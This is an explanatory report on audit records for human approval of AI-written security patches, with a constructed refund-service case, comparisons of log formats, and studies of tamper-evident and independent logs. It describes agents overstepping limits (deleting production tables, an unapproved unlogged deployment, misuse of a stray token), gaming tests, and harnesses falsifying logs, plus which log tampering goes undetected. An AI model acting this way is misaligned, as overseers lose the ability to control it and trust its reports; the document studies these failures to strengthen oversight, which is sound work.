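| 10:30 | Proposal | Agent | Patch 4be1 for all three clusters; other options are switching refunds off or lowering the limit |
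| 10:41 | Tests | Test system | All pass; known side effect: a nightly refund job on cluster C will stop working |
| 11:02 | Authorisation | Authorisation server | Adler approves 4be1 for A and B until Tuesday 11:02, with her reason and a copy of the page she saw |
| 11:20 | Risk acceptance | Risk register | Martin Hale, head of payments, accepts the flaw on C until Friday 17:00, with refunds there limited to £20 |
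| 11:35 | Failed test | Test system | In a final trial on copied customer traffic, 4be1 blocks legitimate partial refunds; nothing goes live |
| 11:52 | New proposal | Agent | Patch d902 replaces 4be1; reason and exact differences attached |
| 12:10 | Tests | Test system | d902 passes, including the test that 4be1 failed |
| 12:11 | Refusal | Deployment system | Agent asks to install d902; no grant covers it |
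| 12:40 | Authorisation | Authorisation server | Adler approves d902 for A and B until Tuesday 12:40 and revokes the grant for 4be1; the old version may return for 30 minutes at most |
| 12:48 | Execution | Deployment system | d902 installed on A and B |
| 13:10 | Recheck | Scanner and Denham | The test request fails on A and B but still works on C; normal refunds work everywhere |

The short codes stand for full hashes. Adler left out cluster C because the nightly job runs there under an account that lacks the new permission. The payments business would bear any losses there, so the decision to accept that risk went to Hale.

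After the failed test, the agent could have corrected how the new check looks up the order behind a partial refund, or skipped the check for partial refunds. Either change would make the test pass, but skipping the check would still let a thief refund £199 of somebody else's £200 order. Adler's approval at 11:02 covered neither repair, and it rested on test results that had turned out to be incomplete. Whichever repair the agent chose, the deployment system refuses the new patch because d902 does not match the hash in the grant. Adler then needs to see the failed test and the differences between the approved patch and d902, because a new summary of d902 alone might not show what the agent had changed.

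She also has to revoke the first grant, which is easy to overlook. Otherwise it stays valid until Tuesday morning, and if somebody skipped the final test, an automatic retry could install the faulty patch with her permission. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, define a separate record type for such changes. Each entry holds the old permission, the new one, what triggered the change and who was responsible, so anyone who reads the entries in order can tell what was allowed at any time.

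Their architecture, an individual proposal to the IETF, has three other types of record: interactions with people, actions on systems, and delegations from one agent to another. A shared identifier links all four types, and each entry points back to the one that prompted it. The shop needs the same kind of link, or a reader might find Adler's second approval and never learn that the first patch had failed.

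The case stays open on Monday evening because cluster C, one of the three clusters, is still vulnerable, so counting the finding as "patched" would be inaccurate. Hale's acceptance expires at 17:00 on Friday, and he must either renew it or make sure that somebody has fixed the nightly job.

### How published record formats compare

Several published formats overlap with this record, though each serves a different purpose. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) sets out a minimum record for weaknesses in what an agent has the power to do, rather than flaws in code. In the paper's example, three developers ran coding agents with approvals switched off, on machines that could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables. This did no harm because the tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, but nothing in the setup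 would have protected an important table. A software patch wouldn't solve this, since every component may be working as designed.

Their record has eight fields, including the owner of any accepted risk, the date on which an exception expires, and closure evidence, which means proof from retesting every affected setup. A lack of further alerts doesn't count as closure evidence, because the same excess power could lead to a different action next time. The recheck in the refund case follows the same logic. None of the fields requires the name of the person who approved the remedy or an exact identifier for the remedy. All three authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents, and they present the record as a proposal that still needs testing.

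The finding schema by Fatouros and colleagues has 22 required fields and is strongest on where a finding came from. It records the model version, the tool calls and their arguments, the agent's searches and confidence, and the evidence. It also records which tier of approval the case requires, but the approval itself goes into a separate audit log. A reader of the finding can therefore see that approval is required, but must follow a link to learn whether anyone gave it.

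*ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026) describes a design for agents that work with maps, satellite images and other spatial data. The design records human decisions in the same history as the machine's steps, so an approval can't sit unnoticed in someone's email. The possible outcomes are to permit an action, deny it, attach conditions or hold it for a person. When a plan changes, the old version stays in the history with the reason for replacing it. The shop's record treats patches 4be1 and d902 the same way. A security team using ANASSA's design would still have to add everything specific to software flaws.

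The most general list comes from the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), the July text of the draft that became AIMS. Its seven minimum audit fields are:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool it wants to use
- the action it requested and the decision on that request
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
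- any later revocation or remedy, with its cause

Zhao and colleagues point out that the list includes the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, and they suggest adding those arguments to the minimum fields. In the refund case, the minimum entries for 4be1 and d902 could both read "deploy to refund service, allowed", differing only in time and identifier. A reader couldn't tell that Adler had approved two different patches.

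Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a way to close part of this gap. Before an action, the system signs a record containing a hash of the authorised request. Afterwards, a paired record holds a hash of the request that the system logged as sent, and a mismatch shows that the request changed in between. This works for patches if the request contains the patch's hash. If the request says only "install the latest version", the two hashes could match even if the code has changed. The field identifying the person behind the agent is optional, and the reference implementation leaves it empty. Munoz works for Keel API, whose material serves as the reference.

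| Published set | Made for | Most useful part | What it lacks for authorising a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salomon and colleagues | Agents with too much power | Risk owner, expiry, proof of closure | Approver, patch hash, what the approver saw |
| Fatouros and colleagues (finding schema) | Security findings at financial firms | Evidence, model, tools | The approval itself, patch hash, recheck |
| Papantoniou and Hilton | Agents that handle spatial data | Human decisions and replaced plans in one history | Fields specific to software flaws, such as severity and patch hash |
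| IETF (AIMS minimum) | Agents' access to tools and data | Who requested what, when, and the decision | The action's arguments, evidence for the finding, tests, recheck |
| Munoz | The same, in signed form | A match between the authorised and sent requests | A required field for the person, evidence for the finding, recheck |

A company probably doesn't need to adopt any of these in full. It could combine the evidence fields from a finding schema with the closure rules from Salomon and colleagues, and put an approval entry that includes the patch's hash between them. Using the same case number on every entry would link them.

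### The agent's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text may not fully explain a patch, but it can help a reviewer. If the agent had considered skipping the check for partial refunds, its reasoning might mention the idea, and Adler would know to look for it.

Reasoning text is another output of the model, so it may leave out whatever led to the action or give a neat account that doesn't match how the model reached its answer. The PocketOS "confession" was written after the action, but even reasoning written beforehand isn't a reliable account of the action's causes. Some models don't expose their reasoning at all. Papantoniou and Hilton require that a reader can reconstruct a whole run without relying on hidden reasoning. For a patch, better evidence is a record of the files the agent read, the tools it called, the tests it ran and the exact lines it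 changed.

So the text can stay as clearly labelled supporting material, but it should never fill the field for the approver's reasons. If the agent drafts those reasons and the engineer merely accepts them, the entry should name the agent as the author.

### Keeping unpatched flaws confidential

On Monday morning, a reader could use the shop's record to steal refunds. It contains a request that works, and Hale's risk acceptance shows that cluster C will stay open until Friday. Adler and Denham need all of this. An outside auditor can usually wait for the technical details until the fix is in, and most customers will never need them.

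Keeping the details out of the main entry is one way to limit the danger. Fatouros and colleagues store references to sensitive evidence instead of copies where possible. Kühlewind and Birkholz want a shared log to allow entries that contain only a hash, with the content stored elsewhere under tighter control. They suggest encrypting any details that must appear in the log so that only a chosen auditor can read them. Anthropic's public ledger already publishes hashes in place of the details.

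A hash protects a secret only if nobody can guess the text behind it. An outsider could compute the hash of "missing permission check, refund service" and look for a match, so the company should add a long random value to the text before hashing it. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that even when an entry's content stays hidden, registering it reveals that something happened at that time, and the links between entries show how the work is structured. A burst of activity around the refund service would give an attacker a useful clue. Using neutral case numbers and keeping the log private until the fix is in place both reduce this risk.

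Secrecy should have an end date too, or the company could use it to hide careless work. The shop might give its auditor access to the technical evidence as soon as all three clusters pass the recheck.

Logs must not contain working credentials, because an agent that found a log full of valid tokens could do far more damage than PocketOS's agent did with one. The IETF draft follows existing advice to record a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself.

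### Staff privacy and retention

The record also shows when Adler approved each request, how long she took and how often she refused. This is useful evidence if her workload was unreasonable. A manager could also use it to rank engineers by speed, which would reward those who read the least of each request.

Staff may respond by manipulating the record. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues on how record-keeping changes organisations. Most of those who reported a change called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, sorted events into flattering categories or falsified entries. An employer can reduce the temptation by stating in advance what it will use the record for. It can also show staff numbers and roles in the everyday view and let only investigators see the matching names. Zhao and colleagues recommend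 that an independent log hold only the fields needed to settle the question being investigated, with limits on access and retention.

The IETF draft leaves the retention period to each organisation's security policy. A sensible minimum is the life of the patch plus the time in which somebody could bring a claim over it. The entries take up little storage, even over many years. Screenshots and full agent transcripts are larger and contain more private material, so the company may want to delete them sooner. It can then use the remaining hash to check that a surviving copy is genuine, but not to recover a lost one.

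Deleting personal data from a linked log can break the links. Cowper (2026), writing about a draft standard for agent logs, describes a "tombstone", an entry that replaces the original and keeps its number, time and links but not the personal data. This works well for customer details that appear in a test. If the shop did it to Adler's approval, it would erase who gave the approval, which the record exists to preserve. Whether a company may refuse such a deletion depends on the law that applies to it.

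### What a small firm can leave out

Software can fill in many of the fields automatically, including hashes, versions, test results and times. Most of the cost is likely to be the time people spend writing the rest. A firm with ten employees could reasonably shorten the record for a low-risk fix, such as a minor library update on an internal tool:

- Without the options considered, it can't show that it looked for a less disruptive remedy.
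- Without the business context, it can't explain why this fix came before others.
- Without a separate validation, it won't know how many of its fixes addressed real flaws, or whether its scanner is any good.
- Without a copy of what the approver saw, it can't defend an employee who relied on a misleading summary.

The oversight record should include a reference to the finding, the patch's hash, the target, the approver, the expiry time, what was installed and the result of the recheck. These fields are enough to establish who approved what and whether it worked. Risk acceptances need an owner and an end date even in the smallest firm, because a forgotten flaw does the same harm whatever the firm's size.

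Standing authorisation can save the firm more effort. Someone writes one full entry for the rule, and each routine fix then cites the version of the rule and the test results that met its conditions. *VITAL* also saves effort by changing its decision record only when the decision changes, not each time somebody modifies the underlying evidence. Otherwise, a nightly scanner would create a new version of the record every day.

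However, "low-risk" is a prediction, and a minor update can still take down a login page. Nobody can honestly fill in afterwards what the approver saw or which options she weighed. The firm should switch to the full record as soon as a test fails or an agent changes a patch after approval. In the refund case, the switch would have happened at 11:35, before any customer noticed a problem.

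## How to tell whether the record is true and complete

The refund shop's record helps Ruth Adler only if other people have good reason to believe it. Four properties of a log matter here, and a log can have some of them without the rest:

- Authenticity: each entry comes from the person or system it names.
- Integrity: nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since.
- Completeness: the log contains every event of the kind it is meant to cover.
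- Accuracy: the entries match what happened.

If the deployment system installs patch d902 on clusters A, B and C but logs only A and B, the entry is authentic and unaltered but inaccurate. If an agent leaves a deployment out of its log, the log is incomplete even if every entry is accurate. Cryptography protects authenticity and integrity well but does little to ensure accuracy or completeness, so a "tamper-proof" log can still omit an important deployment.

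### Chains, signatures and checkpoints

A hash chain links entries by copying the hash of each entry into the next one. Here are three entries from the shop's Monday, with shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:11, deployment system refuses d902 | none | 7c1 |
| 2 | 12:40, Adler approves d902 for A and B | 7c1 | e04 |
| 3 | 12:48, d902 installed on A and B | e04 | 5ab |

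If someone edits entry 1 to hide the refusal, its hash is no longer 7c1. Entry 2 still contains 7c1, and the mismatch exposes the edit. The editor can repair the mismatch by putting the new hash into entry 2. That changes entry 2's hash, so the editor must then update entry 3. Anyone with write access to the whole log can do this without knowing any secret. Editing entry 3 is easier, because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tried edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed them at nine positions but missed them at the last entry.

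A digital signature adds a secret, the private key that the company uses to sign each entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. An intruder without the private key can edit entry 3 but can't sign the new version. The company holds the key, so it could rewrite and re-sign all three entries. It could also drop entry 3 and hand over the other two, whose signatures would still be valid.

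A checkpoint held by another party guards against tampering by the company itself. After entry 3, the shop sends an outsider, called a witness, a short signed statement that the log has three entries and ends in 5ab. If the shop later rewrites those entries, its log no longer matches the witness's copy. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, requires a witness that vouches for a log's continuity to compare each new checkpoint with the last one it accepted, and to treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering. A witness that the company runs itself doesn't count. Entries made since the last checkpoint have no such protection, so with hourly checkpoints somebody could backdate an entry by an hour or so.

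The witness doesn't need to read the log. Many designs use a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) shows that four extra hashes are enough to prove that a record belongs to a log of 16 records. A similarly short proof can show that today's log begins with all of yesterday's. The shop could therefore use a witness without revealing that cluster C was still open to attack.

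A dishonest company might also keep two logs, each with a valid chain, and show one to its auditor and the other to a customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that publishing checkpoints outside the system was the only measure that exposed such a split. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets readers require signatures from several witnesses before they trust a log, which makes a split harder to keep up.

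| Problem | Hash chain alone | With signatures | With outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits an early entry and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An intruder edits the last entry | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The company deletes the latest entries | Missed | Missed | Detected, if a checkpoint covers them |
| The company rewrites and re-signs the log | Missed | Missed | Detected, up to the last checkpoint |
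| The company shows different logs to different readers | Missed | Missed, unless readers compare copies | Detected, if they rely on the same witness |
| An action never enters the log | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| An entry is false from the start | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last two rows apply even when auditors repeatedly challenge the logger. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that nobody trusts the logger and require it to prove that logged events are still present and that the log is consistent with what others saw earlier. Both proofs cover only logged events, so auditors can't use them to detect a deployment that an agent left out of the log when it happened.

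### Making a claim checkable

Suppose a company tells a customer that "a person authorised every AI-written fix deployed in November". Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable only if it specifies four things, which the parties should settle before anyone reads the records. For the November claim, they might be:

- Policy and version: under version 2 of the company's patch policy, each fix must fall within a grant that names the patch's hash and the target systems. A signed-in person must approve the grant before deployment.
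- Actions and period: every fix that the agent wrote and deployed to live systems from 1 to 30 November 2026.
- Records and their writers: the agent's log; the grant log, which the authorisation server writes; and the deployment log, which the deployment system writes. Other teams run the two servers, and the auditor can obtain all three logs.
- Decision rule: how the records lead to a verdict.

This version is narrower than the company's sentence because it omits AI-written patches that an engineer deployed by hand, but the customer can at least see that omission and ask about it. Anyone could tell without reading a log that "Our patching is safe" does not meet the definition.

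The decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action it covers broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every such action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. Zhao and colleagues adapted the approach from professional assurance work, where a practitioner checks before accepting an engagement whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. They haven't yet tested it in an audit.

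### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories, as in their argument about clicks and grants:

1. In one history, the agent deploys 39 fixes in November and logs all of them. A person approved each one beforehand, so the claim is true.
2. In the other, the same 39 deployments happen, but the agent also deploys a fortieth fix without approval and doesn't log it. The claim is false.
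3. The agent's log is identical in both histories, including every hash and signature.
4. A rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong where the fortieth deployment happened, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it didn't.
5. A sound rule, meaning one that never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one, must therefore return "undecidable".

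A record can rule out a fortieth deployment only if it would have looked different had that deployment happened. Adding the grant log doesn't help, because an unapproved deployment leaves no trace there either. A witness doesn't help, because its checkpoint covers only the entries it received, which are the same whether or not the deployment happened. The number of entries doesn't matter, because a record of any length could omit another deployment.

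Contradicting the claim is much easier than establishing it, which requires evidence about every deployment. One deployment that certainly happened is enough to contradict it if a complete grant log contains no grant for that deployment.

Like the argument about grants, the proof assumes that the independent systems keep accurate records and that only the owner of an account uses it. It also assumes that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never invent them, that they can't alter the other systems' records, and that a record described as complete has no gaps.

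These further assumptions can fail in practice:

- If the agent can invent entries, its log no longer proves that a deployment happened, so the auditor needs the deployment system's entry as well.
- If one administrator controls both the agent and the deployment system, that person can remove a deployment from both logs, and "supported" is no longer safe.
- If the grant log has a gap, a missing grant proves nothing.

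Even when all the assumptions hold, the deployment system records only the changes that pass through it. An agent that can change a server directly, as PocketOS's agent could with its stray token, can make a change that appears in none of the three logs.

### Forty deployments and 38 grants

In this constructed case, the deployment system shows 40 deployments from the agent's account in November. The agent's log contains 39 of them, and the authorisation server has matching grants for 38.

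| Deployments | Deployment system | Agent's log | Authorisation server | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Present | Present | Matching grant | Complied with the policy |
| 1, on 12 November | Present | Present | No grant | Broke the policy, if the grant log is complete |
| 1, on 21 November | Present | Absent | No grant | Undecidable |

The deployment on 12 November contradicts the claim. The deployment system shows that it happened, the agent's entry shows that the agent did it, and the server has no grant that covers it. A confirmation in the agent's chat window wouldn't change this, because the policy requires a grant.

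The verdict depends on the grant log being complete for the whole period in which somebody could have issued a valid grant. If the server lost an hour of entries on 11 November, the missing grant might have been among them. The auditor should then call the deployment undecidable and report the lost hour as a separate record-keeping failure.

The deployment on 21 November is harder to judge because engineers also use the agent's account. The agent may have deployed a fix without logging it, or its log may have lost the entry. An engineer may also have installed a patch she wrote herself, which the claim doesn't cover. A record of which program connected to the deployment system could show whether the agent or an engineer deployed it. Comparing the installed patch's hash with those of the agent's proposed patches would also help, though a match would show only who wrote the patch.

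If the company later found a valid grant for 12 November, the claim would become undecidable rather than supported, because the deployment on 21 November would still be unexplained. A score of 38 out of 40 doesn't support the claim either, because the company said "every".

The result also depends on where the auditor starts. All 38 grants lead to a deployment, so an auditor who starts with the grants finds nothing wrong. One who starts with the agent's log finds the 12 November problem, and only one who starts with the deployment log finds both problems. The auditor should compare the logs in both directions to check whether the logged events happened and whether any events are missing from the logs.

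A badly designed log could make even this comparison impossible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the log whether an action complied. If the deployment system didn't record patch hashes, nobody could match its entries to the grants, or tell from the log whether any of the 40 deployments complied.

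### The Hearsay experiment

A harness, the software that runs an agent, passes messages to the model, carries out tool calls and usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares logs written by the harness with a log kept outside it. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and made the harness falsify that log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a statement, which the model never made, that every test had passed.

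The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it over the false log. Comparing that log with the outside log exposed the falsification in all 28. The outside log recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs started, and the files changed. Omitted messages appeared only in the outside log, and fabricated statements appeared only in the harness's log.

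This was an easy test, since the researchers knew what was false. In a harder test, they fixed their comparison rules in advance, ran three harnesses with a model from a different company, and altered copies of 66 records. The comparison caught 64 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Fixing the rules first was important because adding exemptions later can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. On an earlier set of 115 clean records, the rules flagged 37 with the exemptions named beforehand and one after the researchers added more.

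The outside log also revealed gaps that nobody had created on purpose. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, for this reason or similar ones. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

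Reading a record carefully was a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. One AI model flagged 49% of copies with a single carefully made alteration, along with 5% of clean copies. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the clean ones. Panels of three people caught 37% of the altered copies. Asking more models may not help much. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that two agents built on the same underlying model amount to one opinion, though it bases this on a mathematical model rather than observed audits.

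In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's message log, so both received the same false result. The operating system's record of how the test program ended exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. An approver who relies on test results to judge a patch needs them from the system that ran the tests, because an accurate log of what the agent received may still contain a false result.

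The experiment covered five harnesses and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, and all 28 falsified runs used aider. It also assumed that the outside log's operator was honest. A bigger limit for human authorisation is that the researchers ran the three commercial-style coding tools with every confirmation answered in advance. They measured missing and invented agent activity, not missing or invented approvals. The same comparison should work for approvals if a separate server records them, but that still needs testing.

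### Recording actions at a gateway

A gateway can write its record at the moment an agent acts. Aegis, for example, intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It signs its records and links them in a hash chain. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, much less than the seconds a model takes to respond.

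Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 10,000 calls a day would trigger about 120 false alarms, which could become a nuisance. The attack result is weak evidence of how the gateway would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. The timing result is more useful here because it suggests that speed is a weak reason for not keeping records.

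Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed entries). Aegis reaches level 3, but the scale doesn't measure whether a log is complete. A gateway can't record a call that bypasses it. Its log counts as a second record only if the agent's team can't alter it.

A scan of six open-source agent projects reportedly found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. This is indirect evidence about logs, but a tool that accepts unchecked input is an unreliable source of records. When logs are missing, statistical signals hidden in a model's output can help identify which agent wrote which passage. This method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text in the main tests, but it can't recover an approval that nobody recorded.

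### Putting the trail on a blockchain

Verma (2026), in *Blockchain-Enabled Artificial Intelligence and AI Agents for Secure Data Sharing*, proposes recording AI-written patches, validation results and reviewers' sign-offs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold and no single party can easily rewrite. Smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain, would check that a patch had passed each stage before anyone merged it. Verma combines earlier research and reports no experiment on the whole design.

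As in the proof's two histories, if the agent deploys a fortieth fix and sends nothing to the blockchain, the ledger is the same as if that deployment had never happened. The ledger can preserve its 39 entries but can't show that there were only 39 deployments. An on-chain sign-off shows that somebody used a particular key, but that person may not have been the reviewer.

The proposal would be stronger if the deployment system refused every patch without an approval on the blockchain. But the protection would then come from the refusal, so the system could just as well check for a grant from an ordinary authorisation server. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that logs kept by smart contracts need a second writer.

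A blockchain is a good place for checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish only a 32-byte hash and a link to the previous one, and they explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. In their comparison, a blockchain was the only option that didn't require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust, which could matter in a dispute between a company, its software supplier and its hosting provider. They consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper if the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

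Using measured transaction sizes and assumed prices, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that 1,000 checkpoints would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, one checkpoint a day in November would cost about $207 on Ethereum or seven cents on the cheaper network, and someone must still keep the log itself.

### Who could keep the second record

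For most companies, the teams that already run the deployment system and the authorisation server are the obvious choice to keep the records. Their logs record the events that matter, and the extra cost is mainly staff time to separate administrator accounts, add a shared case number and compare the logs each month. With 40 deployments, a person could compare them by hand. But both teams have the same employer, so a senior administrator or a determined executive may be able to access both logs.

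A hosting provider is further removed. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, protects its log files with a chain of digests. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, readers must then trust Amazon, which is awkward if Amazon is a party to the dispute. PocketOS would have had the same difficulty with Railway, whose systems and token design were part of the dispute.

The model provider's copies of calls can also help check the record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their outside log exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. These copies show what the model received and wrote, but not whether a patch reached a live system or whether a person approved it on a separate server.

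An outside witness needs little storage because it keeps checkpoints rather than the log itself, and it can protect the grant log from later rewriting. It can't replace the deployment log because it covers only entries that somebody has already made.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents the job of keeping their audit trails coherent. That makes sense for matching identifiers across logs, but if the operator also writes the agents' logs, another party still has to keep a record to compare them with.

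Dai and colleagues' figures give some idea of how much code, time and storage a detailed outside log needs. Their main mechanism took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format, and added about a millisecond to each model call. The stored data was 2.78 times the size of the original records, but would have been only 1.08 times without repeated copies. A company that wants to check only deployments and grants needs far less.

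The easiest improvement in the November case would be to give the agent an account that nobody else can use. The deployment system's entry for 21 November would then identify the agent, and that deployment would count as a second violation, rather than an open question, because the grant is missing.

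## What existing governance and security tools record

Adler's shop could build its oversight record partly from existing tools. Most companies that write their own software already have a vulnerability scanner, a ticketing system, a code host and a central security log, and each would record part of what happened to patch d902. Some also have a tool for governing their use of AI.

Records from these tools are awkward to combine because they describe different things. AI governance tools mostly describe a model or a use case, security tools describe a weakness or an event, and change tools describe a change. An oversight record has to draw on several of these tools because it links one finding, one decision and one action.

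### Scanners, priorities and exploitability

A scanner's entry usually lists the weakness, the affected machine or file, a severity score and the dates of first and last detection. Once the weakness stops appearing in scans, the scanner marks it as fixed. This is decent evidence that the weakness is gone, but the entry looks much the same whether an engineer patched the software, switched off the machine or narrowed the scan.

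Trackers, which manage findings after a scan, also record some decisions, mostly decisions to close a finding without fixing it. GitHub records which account dismissed a code-scanning alert, when, and the reason, such as a false positive or a choice not to fix. SARIF, a common format for moving scan results between tools, has fields for a suppressed result's status and justification. It has no dedicated field for the person who agreed to suppress it, so exporting a risk acceptance can lose the record of who accepted the risk.

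Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a set of decision trees for choosing how urgently to act on a flaw. Carnegie Mellon University developed it with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The user answers a few questions, such as whether attackers already exploit the flaw, to reach an outcome. In June, CISA issued a directive that ranks security updates on similar grounds. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, lists those grounds as public exposure, known exploitation, automatability and technical impact. A saved SSVC result could show why the shop fixed the refund flaw on Monday instead of waiting for the next release, but it wouldn't identify the fix.

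Suppliers use Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statements to tell customers whether a known flaw affects a product. For example, a router maker that uses wolfSSL might list its routers as "not affected" by CVE-2026-5194 because they never run the vulnerable code. The other standard statuses are "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". A customer could reasonably rely on such a statement when deciding not to patch, but it still has to record that decision as its own.

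### Change tickets and the NIST controls

Change management comes closest to recording authorisation. Under ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, a normal change goes to a "change authority", the person or group who can approve it. Emergency changes follow a faster approval process. Standard changes, which are familiar and low-risk, are authorised in advance. The ticket typically holds the request, the reason, a risk assessment, the approver and a short note on the outcome.

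SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes controls on changes, which FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces. Under control CM-3, an organisation decides which types of change to control and reviews each proposed change of those types. It then approves or rejects the change with security and privacy in mind, documents the decision and keeps the record for a period it chooses.

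An addition to that control, CM-3(1), has software request approval for a change and block it until someone approves it, much as the shop's deployment system refused d902. FedRAMP requires this block only in class D, its most demanding class. Another control, CM-5(4), requires two people to authorise a change, but FedRAMP doesn't include it in any class.

These controls should produce a good record of who approved a change, but they don't specify how precisely the record must identify the change. A ticket that reads "add missing permission check to refund service" could arguably satisfy CM-3 both before and after the agent replaced 4be1 with d902.

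### Code review and build provenance

GitHub, a code host, stores each review with the reviewer's account, the verdict and the hash of the reviewed commit, which is a saved version of the code. Because the hash covers every file in the project, it identifies both the patch and the code around it.

A project can also set GitHub to discard approvals whenever new code is pushed. An approval of 4be1 would then lapse as soon as the agent pushed d902. Without this optional setting, an approval can carry over to code that the reviewer never saw. Code review also ends at the merge, so the pull request wouldn't show that Adler allowed the new version onto clusters A and B but left out C.

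Between the merge and the installation, a build service usually turns the source code into the file that the servers will run. That file has its own hash, which a reader can't match to the commit without further information. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a provenance statement that links the file to the commit by recording which service built the file, from which version of the source and with what inputs. in-toto, a more general framework for signed statements about software, also lets a project's owner specify which key must sign each step.

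Build provenance could therefore show that the file on cluster A came from the code Adler approved, but not why the shop built it. A newer part of SLSA covers the source code, and its highest level requires two trusted people to agree to each change. That would be good evidence of review, although SLSA doesn't require a link to the finding.

### Security logs and agent traces

Central security logs collect events from many systems. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* lists six facts that an audit record must establish under NIST's control AU-3: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. An entry stating that the deployment system installed an update on clusters A and B at 12:48 under the agent's account would probably meet this requirement, even without the patch's hash, the finding or Adler's name.

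Another NIST control, AU-10, requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual "or process acting on behalf of an individual" performed an action. FedRAMP applies this control only in class D, and its version includes approvals among the actions covered. An agent working for Adler counts as a process acting on her behalf, so a company could have strong evidence that her agent approved a patch but no evidence that she did.

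Joining logs by time is a weak substitute for a shared identifier. FedRAMP requires class D services to compile a system-wide audit trail with times that agree within a set tolerance. If the shop made one deployment that Monday, a reader could reasonably connect Adler's approval at 12:40 with the installation at 12:48, but if agents installed 30 patches in those eight minutes, the reader could hardly tell from the times which one Adler had approved.

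In August 2025 NIST issued a minor update to *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). One new control defines an electronic format for logging security events, which NIST expects to help teams reconstruct incidents faster. Another calls for a review of the cause when a software update fails. A common format makes logs easier to combine, but the combined logs will still lack any hash that no system recorded.

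An agent trace records the model calls and tool calls in a run, their inputs and outputs, and how long each step took. OpenTelemetry, a common open format for monitoring software, gives every run a trace identifier. A full trace is the best record of how the agent arrived at d902. It may also contain a confirmation from the agent's own interface, but an approval on a separate server appears only if somebody links it to the trace. Some companies leave prompts and outputs out of their traces for privacy reasons, so those traces show that the agent called an editing tool but not what it wrote.

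### AI governance tools

AI governance platforms usually keep an inventory of models and their uses, with an owner, a risk rating, supporting assessments and approvals. ISO/IEC 42001 is broader. It sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and improving an AI management system within an organisation, as summarised in *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). The NIST AI Risk Management Framework groups its advice under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and covers who oversees an AI system and whether its deployment should go ahead.

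Zhao and colleagues point out that NIST's draft guidance on AI documentation, AI 300-1, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined field for controls such as approval gates.

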